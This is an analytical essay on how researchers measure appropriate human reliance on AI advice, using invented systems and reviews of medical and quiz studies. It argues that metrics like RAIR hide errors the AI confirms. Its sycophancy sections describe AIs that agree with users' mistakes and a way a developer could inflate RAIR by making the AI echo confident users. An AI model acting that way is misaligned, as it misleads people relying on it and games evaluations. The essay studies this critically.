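Campagner and colleagues object to RAIR and RSR, as they do to the switch fraction, because shares of a subset rest on fewer observations. System B's RSR rests on only 10 of 1,000 decisions, while A's rests on 150. Both scores are 70%, but if the decisions are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 89% for B (7 out of 10) and from about 62% to 77% for A (105 out of 150). B's score is therefore compatible with users who follow the AI's wrong advice in most of these cases. Collecting as many relevant cases with B as A supplies in 1,000 decisions would take about 15,000 decisions.

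The problem is worse when researchers calculate the scores for each person separately. In Haduong and Smith's experiment, each participant saw only four reviews with correct advice under each payment rule. If a participant judges all four correctly on her own, her RAIR is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. Someone who is right 55% of the time, whether or not the AI's advice is correct, has about a 9% chance of doing so (0.55⁴).

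Dropping such people from the analysis removes some of those who did best without help. Pooling everyone's cases avoids zero denominators but gives people who make more mistakes more influence on the group's RAIR.

Oversampling the AI's errors, as Schemmer and colleagues did, doesn't in itself distort RAIR or RSR, because each is calculated from only one kind of conflict. But predicting accuracy on ordinary reviews requires reweighting the cases. People may also respond differently to an AI if they notice that it is wrong half the time.

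Another difficulty is that people's initial mistakes help determine which cases count toward their RAIR, so two people who respond to advice in the same way can score differently. Suppose an AI gives correct advice on easy and hard cases, and everyone accepts 90% of its corrections on the easy ones and 30% on the hard ones. A novice who starts out wrong on 50 easy and 50 hard cases accepts 45 corrections on the easy cases and 15 on the hard ones, a RAIR of 60%. An expert who starts out wrong on 10 easy and 40 hard cases accepts 9 and 12, a RAIR of 42%.

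The expert uses advice exactly as well as the novice on any given case, but most of her mistakes are on hard cases, where everyone finds it difficult to accept the AI's correction. A fair comparison of their RAIRs would require cases of similar difficulty.

### Odds ratios as an alternative

Campagner and colleagues propose two replacements, which they call automation bias and self-anchoring bias. The first compares the odds of being misled by wrong advice with the odds of resisting it:

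automation bias = [misled ÷ (N − misled)] ÷ [resisted ÷ (N − resisted)]

Here "misled" is the number of cases coded 100, "resisted" is the number coded 101, and N is the number of all decisions, including those where the AI confirmed the first judgment. Self-anchoring bias has the same form but compares cases where the person refused correct advice (010) with cases where they accepted it (011). Higher values are worse for both measures.

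Automation bias is 0.40 for A and 0.43 for B, and self-anchoring bias is 0.62 for A and 0.64 for B. These values differ slightly between the systems only because N includes all the other cases. Users of both systems give up three correct answers for every seven they keep.

The paper states that automation bias is 0 if and only if RSR is 1, and 1 if and only if RSR is 0. The first claim is right as long as there are cases with a correct first judgment and wrong advice, but the second is a mistake. The formula gives 1 when people follow the wrong advice as often as they resist it, which is an RSR of 0.5. If RSR is 0, nobody resists and the formula divides by zero. The paper also advises reading values well above 1 as evidence of automation bias, which makes sense only if 1 is the midpoint.

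For B, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval for automation bias of roughly 0.1 to 1.7. This is as uninformative as the interval for RSR, since it is compatible both with users who nearly always resist wrong advice and with users who usually follow it. Campagner and colleagues expect their measures to be more precise because they use the whole sample. Here, the other 990 decisions barely help, because in none of them does the AI contradict a user who is right.

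The odds ratios make lopsided behaviour easy to spot. In one of the paper's four medical studies, 12 radiologists looked for injuries in knee MRI scans with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Their automation bias was 0.02 and their self-anchoring bias was 6.94. They hardly ever dropped a correct diagnosis because of the AI's advice, but they rejected its correct advice about six times for every time they accepted it.

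## Why a confirmed wrong judgment goes uncounted

Systems A and B are equally accurate, and their users have the same RAIR and RSR, but B's users finish with 42 fewer correct answers, mainly because they make many more confirmed errors. A confirmed error is a wrong first judgment that the AI repeats and the person keeps, which is pattern 000 when there are two possible answers. Neither RAIR nor RSR counts these errors. A's users make 100 of them, which is 38% of their wrong final decisions, and B's users make 240, which is 78% of theirs.

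### The two reasons for the exclusion

Schemmer and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out the confirmation cases. If the first judgment, the advice and the final decision are all the same, nobody can measure objectively whether the person relied on the AI or on herself. If the final decision differs from both the first judgment and the advice, it is doubtful whether "reliance" is the right word. Their example is a person who starts out wrong, gets wrong advice and still ends up right. They see this as human-AI collaboration, which they consider relevant to team performance but outside the scope of their paper.

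The doubt about the word "reliance" applies to patterns 001 and 110, where the person abandons an answer that the AI has just confirmed. It doesn't apply to confirmed errors, because the final decision matches both the first judgment and the advice. The only argument for leaving out confirmed errors is therefore that nobody can observe what the person relied on.

When an AI confirms a person's wrong judgment, their answers in that single case can't show whether the confirmation affected them. Suppose a doctor misses a fracture, the AI also finds none, and she reports a healthy wrist. She may have been about to look again until the AI reassured her, or she may have ignored it. Her answers would be the same either way. Confidence ratings can help a little, and Campagner and colleagues treat a change in confidence after a confirmation as a sign that the advice had some effect. But a doctor's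 confidence can also change just because she has looked at the X-ray twice.

The claim does not hold for a group. Suppose comparable people take a second look at the 240 cases without advice and correct 24 of their wrong answers (another invented number). B's users corrected none. Chance aside, B's agreement then kept about 24 errors in place, although nobody can say which 24. Similarly, a drug trial can show that a drug causes heart attacks even if it can't identify which patients would otherwise have avoided one.

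*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) has already detected an effect of agreement by comparing two groups of people whom most others judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. Those whose AI took their side rated themselves as more in the right than those whose AI didn't. This comparison can't separate the effect of one AI's agreement from the effect of the other's disagreement. Separating them would require a third group with no AI.

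Schemmer and colleagues suggest a similar inference for cases where collecting a first judgment is impractical. They propose simulating the judgment with a model built from decisions people made without AI advice, and they call this an approximation. But if other people's unaided decisions can substitute for a missing first judgment, they can also be used to estimate how many wrong judgments a second look would have corrected.

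The patterns RAIR does count have a milder version of the same problem. When a doctor changes "healthy" to "fracture" after the AI flags one, RAIR counts this as reliance on the AI, though she might have spotted the fracture on a second look anyway. The problem is milder because a changed answer is better evidence of the AI's influence than an unchanged one.

### Three views of the same case

Raees and Papangelis sort research on appropriate reliance into three "views". Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) had already aligned the same three sets of labels in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*.

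| Pattern code | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Over-reliance | (no label) | Detrimental reliance |
| 001 | Appropriate reliance | (no label) | Beneficial under-reliance |
| 010 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| 011 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| 100 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
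| 101 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| 110 | Under-reliance | (no label) | Detrimental under-reliance |
| 111 | Appropriate reliance | (no label) | Beneficial reliance |

The traditional view uses only the advice and the final decision. Anyone whose final decision matches wrong advice has over-relied, whatever she thought at the start:

over-reliance = wrong advice that the final decision matches ÷ all wrong advice

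This is 145 ÷ 250 = 58% for A and 243 ÷ 250 = 97% for B, so the traditional measure captures a large difference that RAIR and RSR miss. However, it can't show whether the AI caused any of that difference. If A's users had ignored the advice and kept their first judgments, they would still have matched 100 of A's 250 pieces of wrong advice, for an over-reliance of 40%. B's users would have scored 96%. Nearly all of B's score therefore comes from mistakes that users had made before they saw the advice.

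The traditional measure of under-reliance, the share of correct advice that people don't follow, misleads in the opposite direction. Users of A and B both reject 40% of the corrections they are offered, but the measure is 16% for A (120 ÷ 750) and 8.5% for B (64 ÷ 750), which makes B's users look more receptive to good advice. B's figure is lower because B offers fewer corrections and agrees more often with users who are already right.

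Readers also need to check what a paper means by "over-reliance". Schemmer and colleagues use the term only for pattern 100, so over-reliance is 100% minus RSR, or 30% for both systems.

The dominance view comes from *AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023), which defines dominance as the influence that an AI can exert on human judgment, for better or worse. Each label starts with "beneficial" if the final decision is right and "detrimental" if it is wrong, so a confirmed error becomes "detrimental reliance". Campagner and colleagues link this pattern to automation complacency, the habit of not checking a machine's output closely enough. Complacency may often be the right explanation, but a person who ignored the advice and kept her wrong answer would get the same label, even though she did not rely on the AI.

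Naming the pattern also doesn't ensure that anyone counts it. As Casolin and colleagues set them out, the dominance view's two original odds ratios include confirmed errors only in the total number of cases. The ratios were therefore almost the same for A and B, even though B had 140 more confirmed errors. Campagner and colleagues' newer framework adds some measures that do count confirmed errors.

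Leaving the label blank, as the appropriateness view does, is the most careful of the three options for a single case, because it avoids any claim about what the person relied on. But the case is then missing from the results, and a reader may assume that nothing went wrong.

### How common the exclusion is

Raees and Papangelis started from 729 search results and kept 22 peer-reviewed experiments that measured appropriate reliance from people's behaviour. Ten use the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. The traditional view is more common in the older studies. Schemmer and colleagues published the appropriateness view only in 2023, so it has quickly become as common as the traditional view.

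Ten of the studies report RAIR and nine report RSR. Sixteen report the accuracy of final decisions. Confirmed errors lower that accuracy, but accuracy alone doesn't show how many of the mistakes were confirmed errors. Only about five studies compare accuracy with and without AI advice.

Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, whose first judgments will often be wrong, so the advice probably had many chances to confirm an error. Raees and Papangelis call for common measures and suggest that one shared framework could cover the conflict patterns, in which either the first judgment or the advice is correct, but not both. A standard built on those patterns alone would permanently exclude confirmed errors.

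The experiment in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) shows what the exclusion can hide. In it, 46 people decided whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, judging 60 patients with each of two AI tools. The researchers had trained one tool on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other mostly on dengue cases. They chose the patients so that each tool was right half the time.

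Von Felten and colleagues state that reliance "cannot be inferred" when the first judgment and the advice agree, and they use the standard formulas for RAIR and RSR. With the balanced tool, average RAIR was 55% and RSR was 58%. With the dengue-heavy tool, RAIR was 12% and RSR was 75%, so people mostly stuck to their own answers.

But as people worked through the cases with the dengue-heavy tool, they also chose dengue more often in their first judgments, before seeing the advice for that patient. The researchers added this analysis after registering their plan, and the sample was small, so the finding needs repeating.

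If the drift is real, it affects which cases the two measures include. Suppose the tool wrongly diagnoses a cold as dengue. If a participant first answers "cold", her answer conflicts with the tool's, so the case counts towards RSR. Once she has started making the same mistake, she first answers "dengue" herself. Her answer now matches the tool's, she keeps it, and the case no longer counts towards either measure. RSR could stay at 75% while she makes more and more of the tool's mistakes. Von Felten and colleagues noticed the drift only because they also counted how often people chose each disease.

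### When the advice depends on the first judgment

The exclusion would matter less if every AI confirmed about the same share of wrong judgments. The invented data show how much this share can vary. In each row below, 400 of 1,000 first judgments are wrong, the AI is right in 750 cases, RAIR is 60% and RSR is 70%. The rows differ only in how the AI's correct answers are divided between users who start out wrong and users who start out right.

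| AI's accuracy when the user is wrong (invented data) | AI's accuracy when the user is right | Conflict cases | Confirmed errors | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 58.3% | 650 | 0 | 76.5% |
| 75% (system A) | 75% | 450 | 100 | 73.5% |
| 40% (system B) | 98.3% | 170 | 240 | 69.3% |

The AI's accuracy, RAIR and RSR are the same in all three rows, so a paper that reported only these measures would not show that confirmed errors range from none to 240.

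Each time the AI's accuracy for users whose first judgment was wrong drops by ten percentage points, there are 40 more confirmed errors and 12 fewer correct final answers. Users lose 24 corrections they would have accepted, but gain 12 correct answers because the AI misleads fewer of the people who were right.

A more sycophantic AI sits lower in this table because the more it adapts its advice to what users already think, the less often it contradicts them when they are wrong. A offers a correction for 75% of the wrong first judgments, so those count towards RAIR, while B does so for only 40%. In the other 60%, the user needed help and got none, and RAIR leaves these cases out.

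Sycophancy also makes agreement less informative. Before any advice, a user's answer has a 60% chance of being right. If A agrees with it, the chance rises to 82% (450 ÷ 550). If B agrees, it rises only to 71% (590 ÷ 830). If an AI always agreed, the chance would stay at 60%.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) describes an experimental assistant that comes close to this extreme. Its instructions tell it to agree with any answer the user states, even if it has doubts, and never to contradict the user directly. If it always obeyed, there would be no conflict cases, and RAIR and RSR would both be 0 ÷ 0. A researcher using only these two measures would then have no result to report.

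There is some evidence that real advice depends on the user's first answer. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), people ranked items for a survival scenario and then received advice from an AI assistant. Those whose first rankings were more accurate got better advice. The advice was also worse when it repeated more of the user's mistakes, but that is almost true by definition, because each repeated mistake makes the advice less accurate.

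A link between the user's accuracy and the AI's doesn't prove sycophancy, however, because some cases are hard for everyone. An AI that never sees the user's answer could still produce B's pattern counts if it tended to misread the same X-rays as the doctors. A researcher could tell the two explanations apart by asking the AI about the same cases without giving it the user's answer. RAIR excludes the confirmed errors in either case.

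Sycophantic advice doesn't necessarily make decisions worse. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision. After participants formed an initial leaning, the researchers randomly assigned them to no chat, an ordinary AI chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic. Even the ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it, but talking to it made people's choices less polarised on average.

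One possible reason is that, even with 63% more supporting arguments than opposing ones, there were still about ten opposing arguments for every sixteen supporting ones, and some of the ten may have been new to the participant. System B is a harsher case because it gives an answer with no arguments on either side. Less polarised choices also aren't necessarily more accurate.

Leaving out confirmed errors also makes RAIR easy to inflate. Suppose A's developer could predict the 120 cases in which users reject a correct answer, and changed the system to agree with the user in those cases. All 120 would become confirmed errors. RAIR would rise from 60% to 100%, because users accept every correction that remains. The AI's accuracy would fall from 75% to 63%, and final accuracy would stay at 73.5%. No developer could predict those cases perfectly, but a chatbot that switches to the user's answer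 whenever the user sounds confident would also raise RAIR.

### What RAIR and RSR are for

The best defence of the exclusion is that RAIR and RSR were meant to measure how well a person tells good advice from bad, not the total effect of an AI. B's users handle contradiction exactly as well as A's users. Lowering their score for 240 confirmed errors would penalise them for B's failure to contradict them. It would also combine how people respond to a correction with how often the AI offers one, and a designer needs to know these separately.

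This defence works well for the experiment that introduced the measures. Schemmer and colleagues compared two groups who judged hotel reviews with the same classifier, whose prediction for each review didn't depend on the participant's answer. Any difference between the groups in how often the AI confirmed a mistake could come only from the participants' first judgments or from which reviews they saw, so comparing the groups on conflict cases was a sensible way to test whether explanations helped people judge the advice. The same comparison is much less sensible for two chatbots that have each read the user's answer before replying.

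Even as a measure of skill, the pair is incomplete. Schemmer and colleagues want people to rely on correct advice and reject incorrect advice, which includes advice that repeats a person's own mistake. Suppose a doctor misses a fracture, the AI also reports none, and the doctor then looks again and finds it. The doctor has rejected incorrect advice, and arguably did something harder than a colleague who kept a correct diagnosis when the AI gave a wrong one, but RSR counts only the colleague's decision.

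## Experiments in which the AI repeated a wrong first answer

A few researchers have directly studied what people do after an AI repeats their mistake. The doctors and quiz players in these experiments usually kept the wrong answer, and a group of pathologists may have done the same. But none of the participants reconsidered the same cases without advice, so it is hard to tell how many mistakes they kept because of the AI.

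### Doctors whose wrong diagnosis the AI confirmed

In the doctoral thesis *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, Rosenbacke (2025) asked 11 physicians from three Swedish hospitals to judge which young children were at risk of recurrent middle ear infections. The cases came from an earlier vaccination trial with carefully documented diagnoses. Each physician first judged a case alone, then saw the AI's advice, then saw an explanation of that advice, and could revise the judgment after each step. The physicians thought aloud throughout. Rosenbacke deliberately used an AI that was wrong 40% of the time, and collected 330 judgments in total.

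Almost none of the physicians changed a wrong diagnosis after the AI confirmed it, and these confirmed errors made up two thirds of all errors in the study. Rosenbacke reports a rate of 26% for them. If that means 26% of all judgments, the equivalent figures are 10% for invented system A and 24% for invented system B.

The two-thirds figure depends heavily on how often the AI was wrong. A confirmed error requires wrong advice, so the rate here could have been at most 40%. Rosenbacke also reanalysed data that Chanda and colleagues collected from 109 clinicians diagnosing melanoma with an AI that was right 80% of the time. In that data the rate was 6.7% (the thesis also gives it as 9%), and the maximum possible was 20%.

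It is also unclear whether the AI's agreement made the physicians keep their wrong answers. They kept their first diagnosis in about two thirds of cases after seeing the advice, and about half still kept it after seeing the explanation. People this reluctant to change their minds would probably have kept most of their wrong answers without any advice.

The thesis nevertheless claims that confirmed errors can reduce accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. But these physicians were already wrong before they saw the advice, so the AI reduced their accuracy only where they would otherwise have found the right answer. The study cannot estimate how often they would have.

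The physicians' spoken reasoning is better evidence that the AI mattered. They worked hard to understand why the AI contradicted them, but when it agreed with them, they overlooked the possibility that it was wrong. This fits the idea that agreement ends the search for other explanations, although the physicians might have stopped searching at that point anyway. Rosenbacke acknowledges that the researcher's presence may have changed how they behaved.

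Kempt and Nagel propose that a hospital using AI as a second opinion should take no further action if the AI agrees with the doctor, and should ask another doctor if it disagrees substantially. Rosenbacke objects that two thirds of the errors in the Swedish study occurred when the AI agreed. This is a good objection whether or not the AI caused the errors, because the rule would never send those cases to another doctor.

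### Quiz teams with two AI advisers

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, compared human players' wrong first answers that an AI repeated with those that no AI repeated. They ran two trivia tournaments for 23 experienced quiz players in nine teams. Each team picked two AI teammates from a pool of 16 systems. On the bonus questions, the human players first agreed on an answer. They then saw each AI's answer, confidence score and explanation, and gave a final answer, which could be their first answer, an AI's or a new one.

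A correction counted as missed when a team's first answer was wrong, the right answer appeared somewhere in the AIs' output, and the team kept its own answer. Teams missed 3.9% of corrections overall, but 64.5% when one AI repeated their wrong answer and the other gave the right one.

The first percentage is based on 998 cases and the second on 31. That makes about 39 missed corrections overall, 20 of them in those 31 cases, so about 3% of the opportunities accounted for half of the misses. With only 31 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 64.5% runs from about 47% to 79%, and it should be wider because the same nine teams supplied all 31.

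The figure of 998 seems inconsistent with the paper's other numbers. It reports 1,440 bonus responses and 42.8% accuracy on first answers, which leaves about 824 wrong first answers. Using 824 instead would raise the overall rate from 3.9% to 4.7%, so the discrepancy can't explain the gap.

A more serious concern is that most teams in the 998 cases were unsure of their first answer, and unsure teams will naturally take whatever the AI offers. Teams whose wrong answer an AI repeated were more often confident. The paper's breakdown makes it possible to compare teams with similar confidence:

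| Team's confidence in its wrong answer | Corrections missed when one AI repeated the answer | Corrections missed when neither AI repeated it |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 81.0% of 21 | 8.3% of 157 |
| Unsure | 30.0% of 10 | 0.7% of 810 |
| All | 64.5% of 31 | 2.0% of 967 |

Among confident teams, those whose AI repeated their wrong first answer were still about ten times as likely to miss the correction, so confidence accounts for only part of the difference.

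Gor and colleagues' definition of a miss exaggerates this contrast, however. When one AI is right and the other is wrong, a team that trusts the wrong one ignores the right answer. This counts as a miss if the wrong AI repeated the team's answer and the team kept it, but not if the AI suggested a different wrong answer and the team switched to it. The paper also reports that teams without the right answer picked out the correct AI 83.3% of the time, so they failed about 17% of the time. Comparing that figure with 64.5% is fairer, and the gap is still large.

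Even so, the AI's agreement may not have caused teams to keep their wrong answers. A wrong answer that both a team of experts and an AI give is probably tempting, and the team might have kept it whatever the AIs said. Gor and colleagues say that their design can't establish causes. That would require randomising when the AI agrees. The chatbot experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* did something like this, but its result on how polarised people's choices became doesn't show whether people kept wrong answers.

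The researchers blame confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what you already believe. But keeping an answer that an AI supported was usually sensible in this tournament. In 604 cases, a team's first answer was right and an AI agreed with it, and teams abandoned only about three of these answers. If teams had always kept a supported answer, they would have missed all 31 corrections above but kept all 604 right answers.

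Those 31 cases are also milder than an ordinary confirmed error, because the right answer was on the screen. If both AIs are wrong and their output doesn't include the right answer, the team has no correction to miss, so the measure leaves the case out, as RAIR does. Teams reached the right answer in 5.5% of cases where neither they nor the AIs had it at first, though in some of these the AIs had given wrong answers that differed from the team's.

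### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

When the answer is a number, an AI can be close to your mistake without repeating it exactly. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, asked 28 pathology professionals, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue image. This percentage matters because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells.

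Participants working alone made estimates for 20 images, then did so again for the same 20 two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real cell-detection model that was very accurate on about half of the images and made large errors on others.

Participants made their first judgment two weeks before they saw the advice, so this isn't quite the judge-advisor procedure. People rarely give exactly the same estimate twice, so the final estimate could differ from the first even if the AI had no effect.

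To look for confirmation bias, the researchers picked out 216 of the 560 cases. In these, the final estimate was more than five percentage points off, and the first estimate, the AI's and the final one were all too high or all too low. They then used a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants to relate two gaps:

- the gap between the AI's estimate and the first estimate
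- the gap between the final estimate and the AI's estimate

The coefficient was 0.61, so for every ten points between the pathologist's first estimate and the AI's, the final estimate was about six points from the AI's. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign of confirmation bias, because pathologists' final estimates were closer to the AI's when the AI's had been closer to their own wrong first estimates.

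But a pathologist who ignored the AI would show the same pattern even more strongly. If she estimates 40% both times, her final estimate is 5 points away from an AI estimate of 45% and 30 points away from one of 70%. Her first estimate is always exactly as far from the AI's as her final one, so her coefficient is 1. A pathologist who always copies the AI has no gap at the end and a coefficient of 0.

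For people in between, who move a fixed share of the way towards the advice, the relationship is

final gap = (1 − weight of advice) × first gap

A coefficient of 0.61 therefore corresponds to moving about 39% of the way towards the AI, whether it is near or far. The measure goes up as the AI's influence goes down. (With both gaps subtracted in the order the paper prints, the coefficient would be negative, so the analysis presumably reversed one of them.)

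The pattern also appeared when the final estimate was accurate. In a supplementary analysis of all 560 cases, the coefficient was 0.52 when the final estimate was within five points of the truth and 0.49 when it was more than 12 points off.

### Giving more weight to advice that agrees

Rosbach and colleagues recognised that their first result could have come from pathologists who ignored the AI or always gave it the same weight. In a second analysis, they therefore measured how much weight pathologists gave to their own first estimate and to the AI's when making their final estimate. They analysed 78 cases where the AI's estimate was within 15 points of a wrong first estimate separately from 139 where it was further away.

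| | AI within 15 points | AI further away |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on own first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |

Participants seem to have given the AI's advice more weight when it was close to their own first answer, as confirmation bias predicts. However, the weights for close advice are very imprecise. The reported standard errors imply a standard error of about 0.18 for the 0.17 difference between 0.60 and 0.43, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

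One reason for the imprecision is that the pathologist's first estimate and the AI's were never more than 15 points apart in the close group, which makes it hard to model which of them the final estimate followed. The two groups also differ in other ways. The close group includes only cases where the AI was wrong in the same direction as the pathologist, while the distant group also includes cases where the AI was right, so its advice may have deserved a different weight.

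They also calculated how much each person relied on the AI:

reliance = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ (|final estimate − AI's estimate| + |final estimate − first estimate|)

The average score was 0.55 for close advice and 0.49 for distant advice. But ordinary inconsistency can raise the score for close advice. A pathologist who ignores the AI might say 40% the first time and 43% the second. If the AI's estimate is 42%, her score is 3 ÷ (1 + 3) = 0.75. If it is 70%, her score is 3 ÷ (27 + 3) = 0.10. If her second answer were 37% instead, the scores would be 0.38 and 0.08. Close advice looks more influential in both cases, although she ignored the AI.

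The score of 0.49 for distant advice is harder to explain this way. It suggests the AI changed people's answers when it disagreed with them, but it isn't evidence that the AI stopped them from correcting their mistakes when it agreed.

### Confidence and time pressure

The pathologists rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In the round with the AI, they averaged 3.87 when its advice was close to their wrong first estimate and 3.24 when it was further away. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the false reassurance made the pathologists more confident. But the two averages come from different cases, and the pathologists may already have felt surer about the first set before they saw any advice. The researchers recorded confidence in both rounds, so comparing how much it changed in each set would have been more convincing.

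A later analysis, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), does compare the rounds, across all images. Pathologists' average confidence rose from 3.30 alone to 3.64 with the AI. These averages include images on which the AI disagreed with the pathologist, so the rise doesn't measure the effect of confirmation. The AI round also always came second, so practice could explain some of the rise.

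The researchers conclude that time pressure seemed to weaken the pathologists' confirmation bias, as the coefficient fell from 0.65 without the countdown to 0.56 with it. They had expected time pressure to strengthen the bias.

A simpler reading is that people relied more on the AI when they were in a hurry. If the coefficient is the weight people put on their own first estimate, its fall means that they moved 44% of the way towards the AI's estimate, up from 35%. The reliance score also rose, from 0.49 to 0.55. In the 2026 analysis by Rosbach and colleagues, which used all 560 cases, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under the countdown. These results don't show whether hurried pathologists were more or less likely to keep a mistake that the AI also made.

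### Correct judgments given up for wrong advice

A companion paper, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), examines the opposite mistake, in which a pathologist abandons a correct first answer because of the AI's advice. This happened in 7% of cases. The two papers evidently use the same data, since both report 28 participants remaining from 31, the same task and an identical test result for the effect of the countdown on reliance.

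The companion paper turns the estimates into a two-answer task. An estimate counts as correct if it is on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for direct DNA sequencing. In 67 cases, pathologists moved their estimate to the AI's side of this threshold. In 29 of them they corrected a mistake (pattern 011), and in 38 they replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one (pattern 100). The 7% is 38 divided by all 560 estimates made with the AI.

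It is therefore not the share of correct judgments that people abandoned when the AI wrongly contradicted them, which is 100% minus RSR. Calculating that share requires knowing how often people received wrong advice after a correct first judgment. The choice of denominator can make a large difference. Users of systems A and B both abandon 30% of their correct judgments when the AI wrongly contradicts them, but the rate calculated as in the companion paper is 4.5% for system A and 0.3% for system B.

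The AI may not have caused all of the 38 changes or all of the 29 corrections. Even without advice, a pathologist might say 24% at first and 26% two weeks later, which is enough to cross the threshold.

Rosbach and colleagues suggest that automation bias may not be the main bias in this kind of work, because people so rarely followed the AI from a right answer to a wrong one. That may be true, but the 7% excludes confirmed errors, so it can't show whether they were more common. The AI also seems to have helped overall, since the average error fell from about 14.4 percentage points alone to 12.0 with the AI, though practice could again explain part of the improvement.

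### How far the AI pulled the estimates

*Stuck on Suggestions* extends the companion paper by looking for anchoring, in which a number you have seen pulls your own estimate towards it. Over all 560 cases, the weights in the final estimate were 0.55 for the pathologist's first estimate and 0.44 for the AI's. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the AI's estimate pulled people nearly as strongly as their own first estimate.

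The AI may not have caused all of that pull, because the pathologist and the AI were looking at the same image. If her first estimate was unusually low for that image, her second would probably be higher, and so closer to an accurate AI's estimate, even without the AI. In the model, that change would appear as an effect of the AI.

Participants gave the AI's advice less weight when it was poor, but they still gave it some, which suggests that at least some of the AI's influence was real. A further round without the AI would have shown how much.

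Like the weight of advice, their reliance score is undefined when the AI gives the same number as the pathologist's first estimate and she keeps it. The researchers therefore dropped all 11 such cases, leaving 549 of the 560.

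## Measures that count confirmed errors

Any study that records first judgments can count confirmed errors, even if every participant used an AI. Researchers can't tell from these counts how many of the errors the AI caused, but they can tell how often it left a mistake uncorrected and how many mistakes people eventually corrected.

### Counting repeated and corrected mistakes

The most direct measure is the confirmation rate among wrong first judgments:

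confirmation rate = wrong first judgments that the AI repeats ÷ all wrong first judgments

This is 100 ÷ 400 = 25% for system A and 240 ÷ 400 = 60% for system B. It uses only the users' first judgments and the AI's advice, so how users respond to the advice can't affect it. It measures how far the AI's mistakes overlap with those of its users.

Like RAIR, this rate depends on which cases people get wrong. Suppose each case has two possible answers, and an AI is wrong on 10% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones, regardless of the user's answer. The earlier novice makes mistakes on 50 easy and 50 hard cases, and the AI repeats 30 of those 100 mistakes on average. The expert makes mistakes on 10 easy and 40 hard cases, and the AI repeats 21 of those 50 on average, or 42%. A fair comparison of two AIs therefore needs similar users and similar cases.

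The overall correction rate also looks at what happened next:

overall correction rate = wrong first judgments that end correct ÷ all wrong first judgments

This rate is 180 ÷ 400 = 45% for A and 96 ÷ 400 = 24% for B. It falls with every confirmed error, unlike RAIR, which is 60% for both systems.

The two rates are closely related. In a task with two possible answers, an AI that contradicts a wrong answer must be giving the right one. If nobody changes an answer that the AI has confirmed, then

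overall correction rate = RAIR × (1 − confirmation rate)

System A contradicts 75% of its users' mistakes, and they accept 60% of those corrections, so the rate is 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45. System B contradicts only 40%, and its users also accept 60% of the corrections, so its rate is 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24, or 96 of 400 mistakes. If B's users had also looked again and corrected 24 of the 240 mistakes that the AI repeated (pattern 001), the rate would be 120 ÷ 400 = 30%.

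The overall correction rate depends on both how often the AI offers corrections and how people respond to them, so a designer can't tell from it what to fix. B's 24% could equally come from an AI that contradicts 75% of mistakes and users who accept only 32% of its corrections. Those users might need training or better explanations, while B's users need an AI that contradicts them more often when they are wrong.

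The overall correction rate is also easier to calculate for individuals. Casolin and colleagues had people identify birds in 12 pictures with an AI that was right about seven of them. A participant whose first answers all matched the AI's would have no conflict cases, so her RAIR and RSR would both be 0 ÷ 0. The researchers set both to 50% because they considered that neither appropriate nor inappropriate reliance. But she would have been wrong at first on five pictures, and if she kept those answers, her overall correction rate would be 0%. The 50% would make her look like an average user of advice, although she never received a correction.

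An AI can score well on both of the new rates by disagreeing with the user, which is a serious weakness. An AI that always gives the opposite of the user's answer has a confirmation rate of 0%. With the invented users' usual RAIR of 60%, its overall correction rate is also 60%, well above A's 45%. But it also contradicts all 600 correct first judgments, and with an RSR of 70%, users give up 180 of them. They finish with 660 correct answers, compared with 735 for A and 693 for B.

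The overall correction rate therefore needs to be reported with the share of correct first judgments that end correct. That share is 92.5% for A, 99.5% for B and 70% for the AI that always disagrees. These two rates and the accuracy of the first judgments determine final accuracy, which for A is 0.40 × 0.45 + 0.60 × 0.925 = 0.735.

### Errors among final agreements

Campagner and colleagues include a different count in their framework:

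error rate in agreement = wrong final decisions that match the AI ÷ all final decisions that match the AI

Among final decisions that agreed with the AI, 145 of 775 (18.7%) were wrong for A and 243 of 929 (26.2%) were wrong for B. These wrong decisions include confirmed errors and correct answers that people gave up to follow the AI. A hospital could calculate this rate without recording doctors' first judgments, as long as it later learned the right diagnoses.

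The error rate in agreement is useful for deciding how far to trust an agreement, but it is a poor measure of how well people use advice. If A's users had ignored the AI completely, they would have matched it in 550 cases and been wrong in 100 of them. That error rate of 18.2% is slightly better than the actual 18.7%, even though they would have given 135 fewer correct answers overall.

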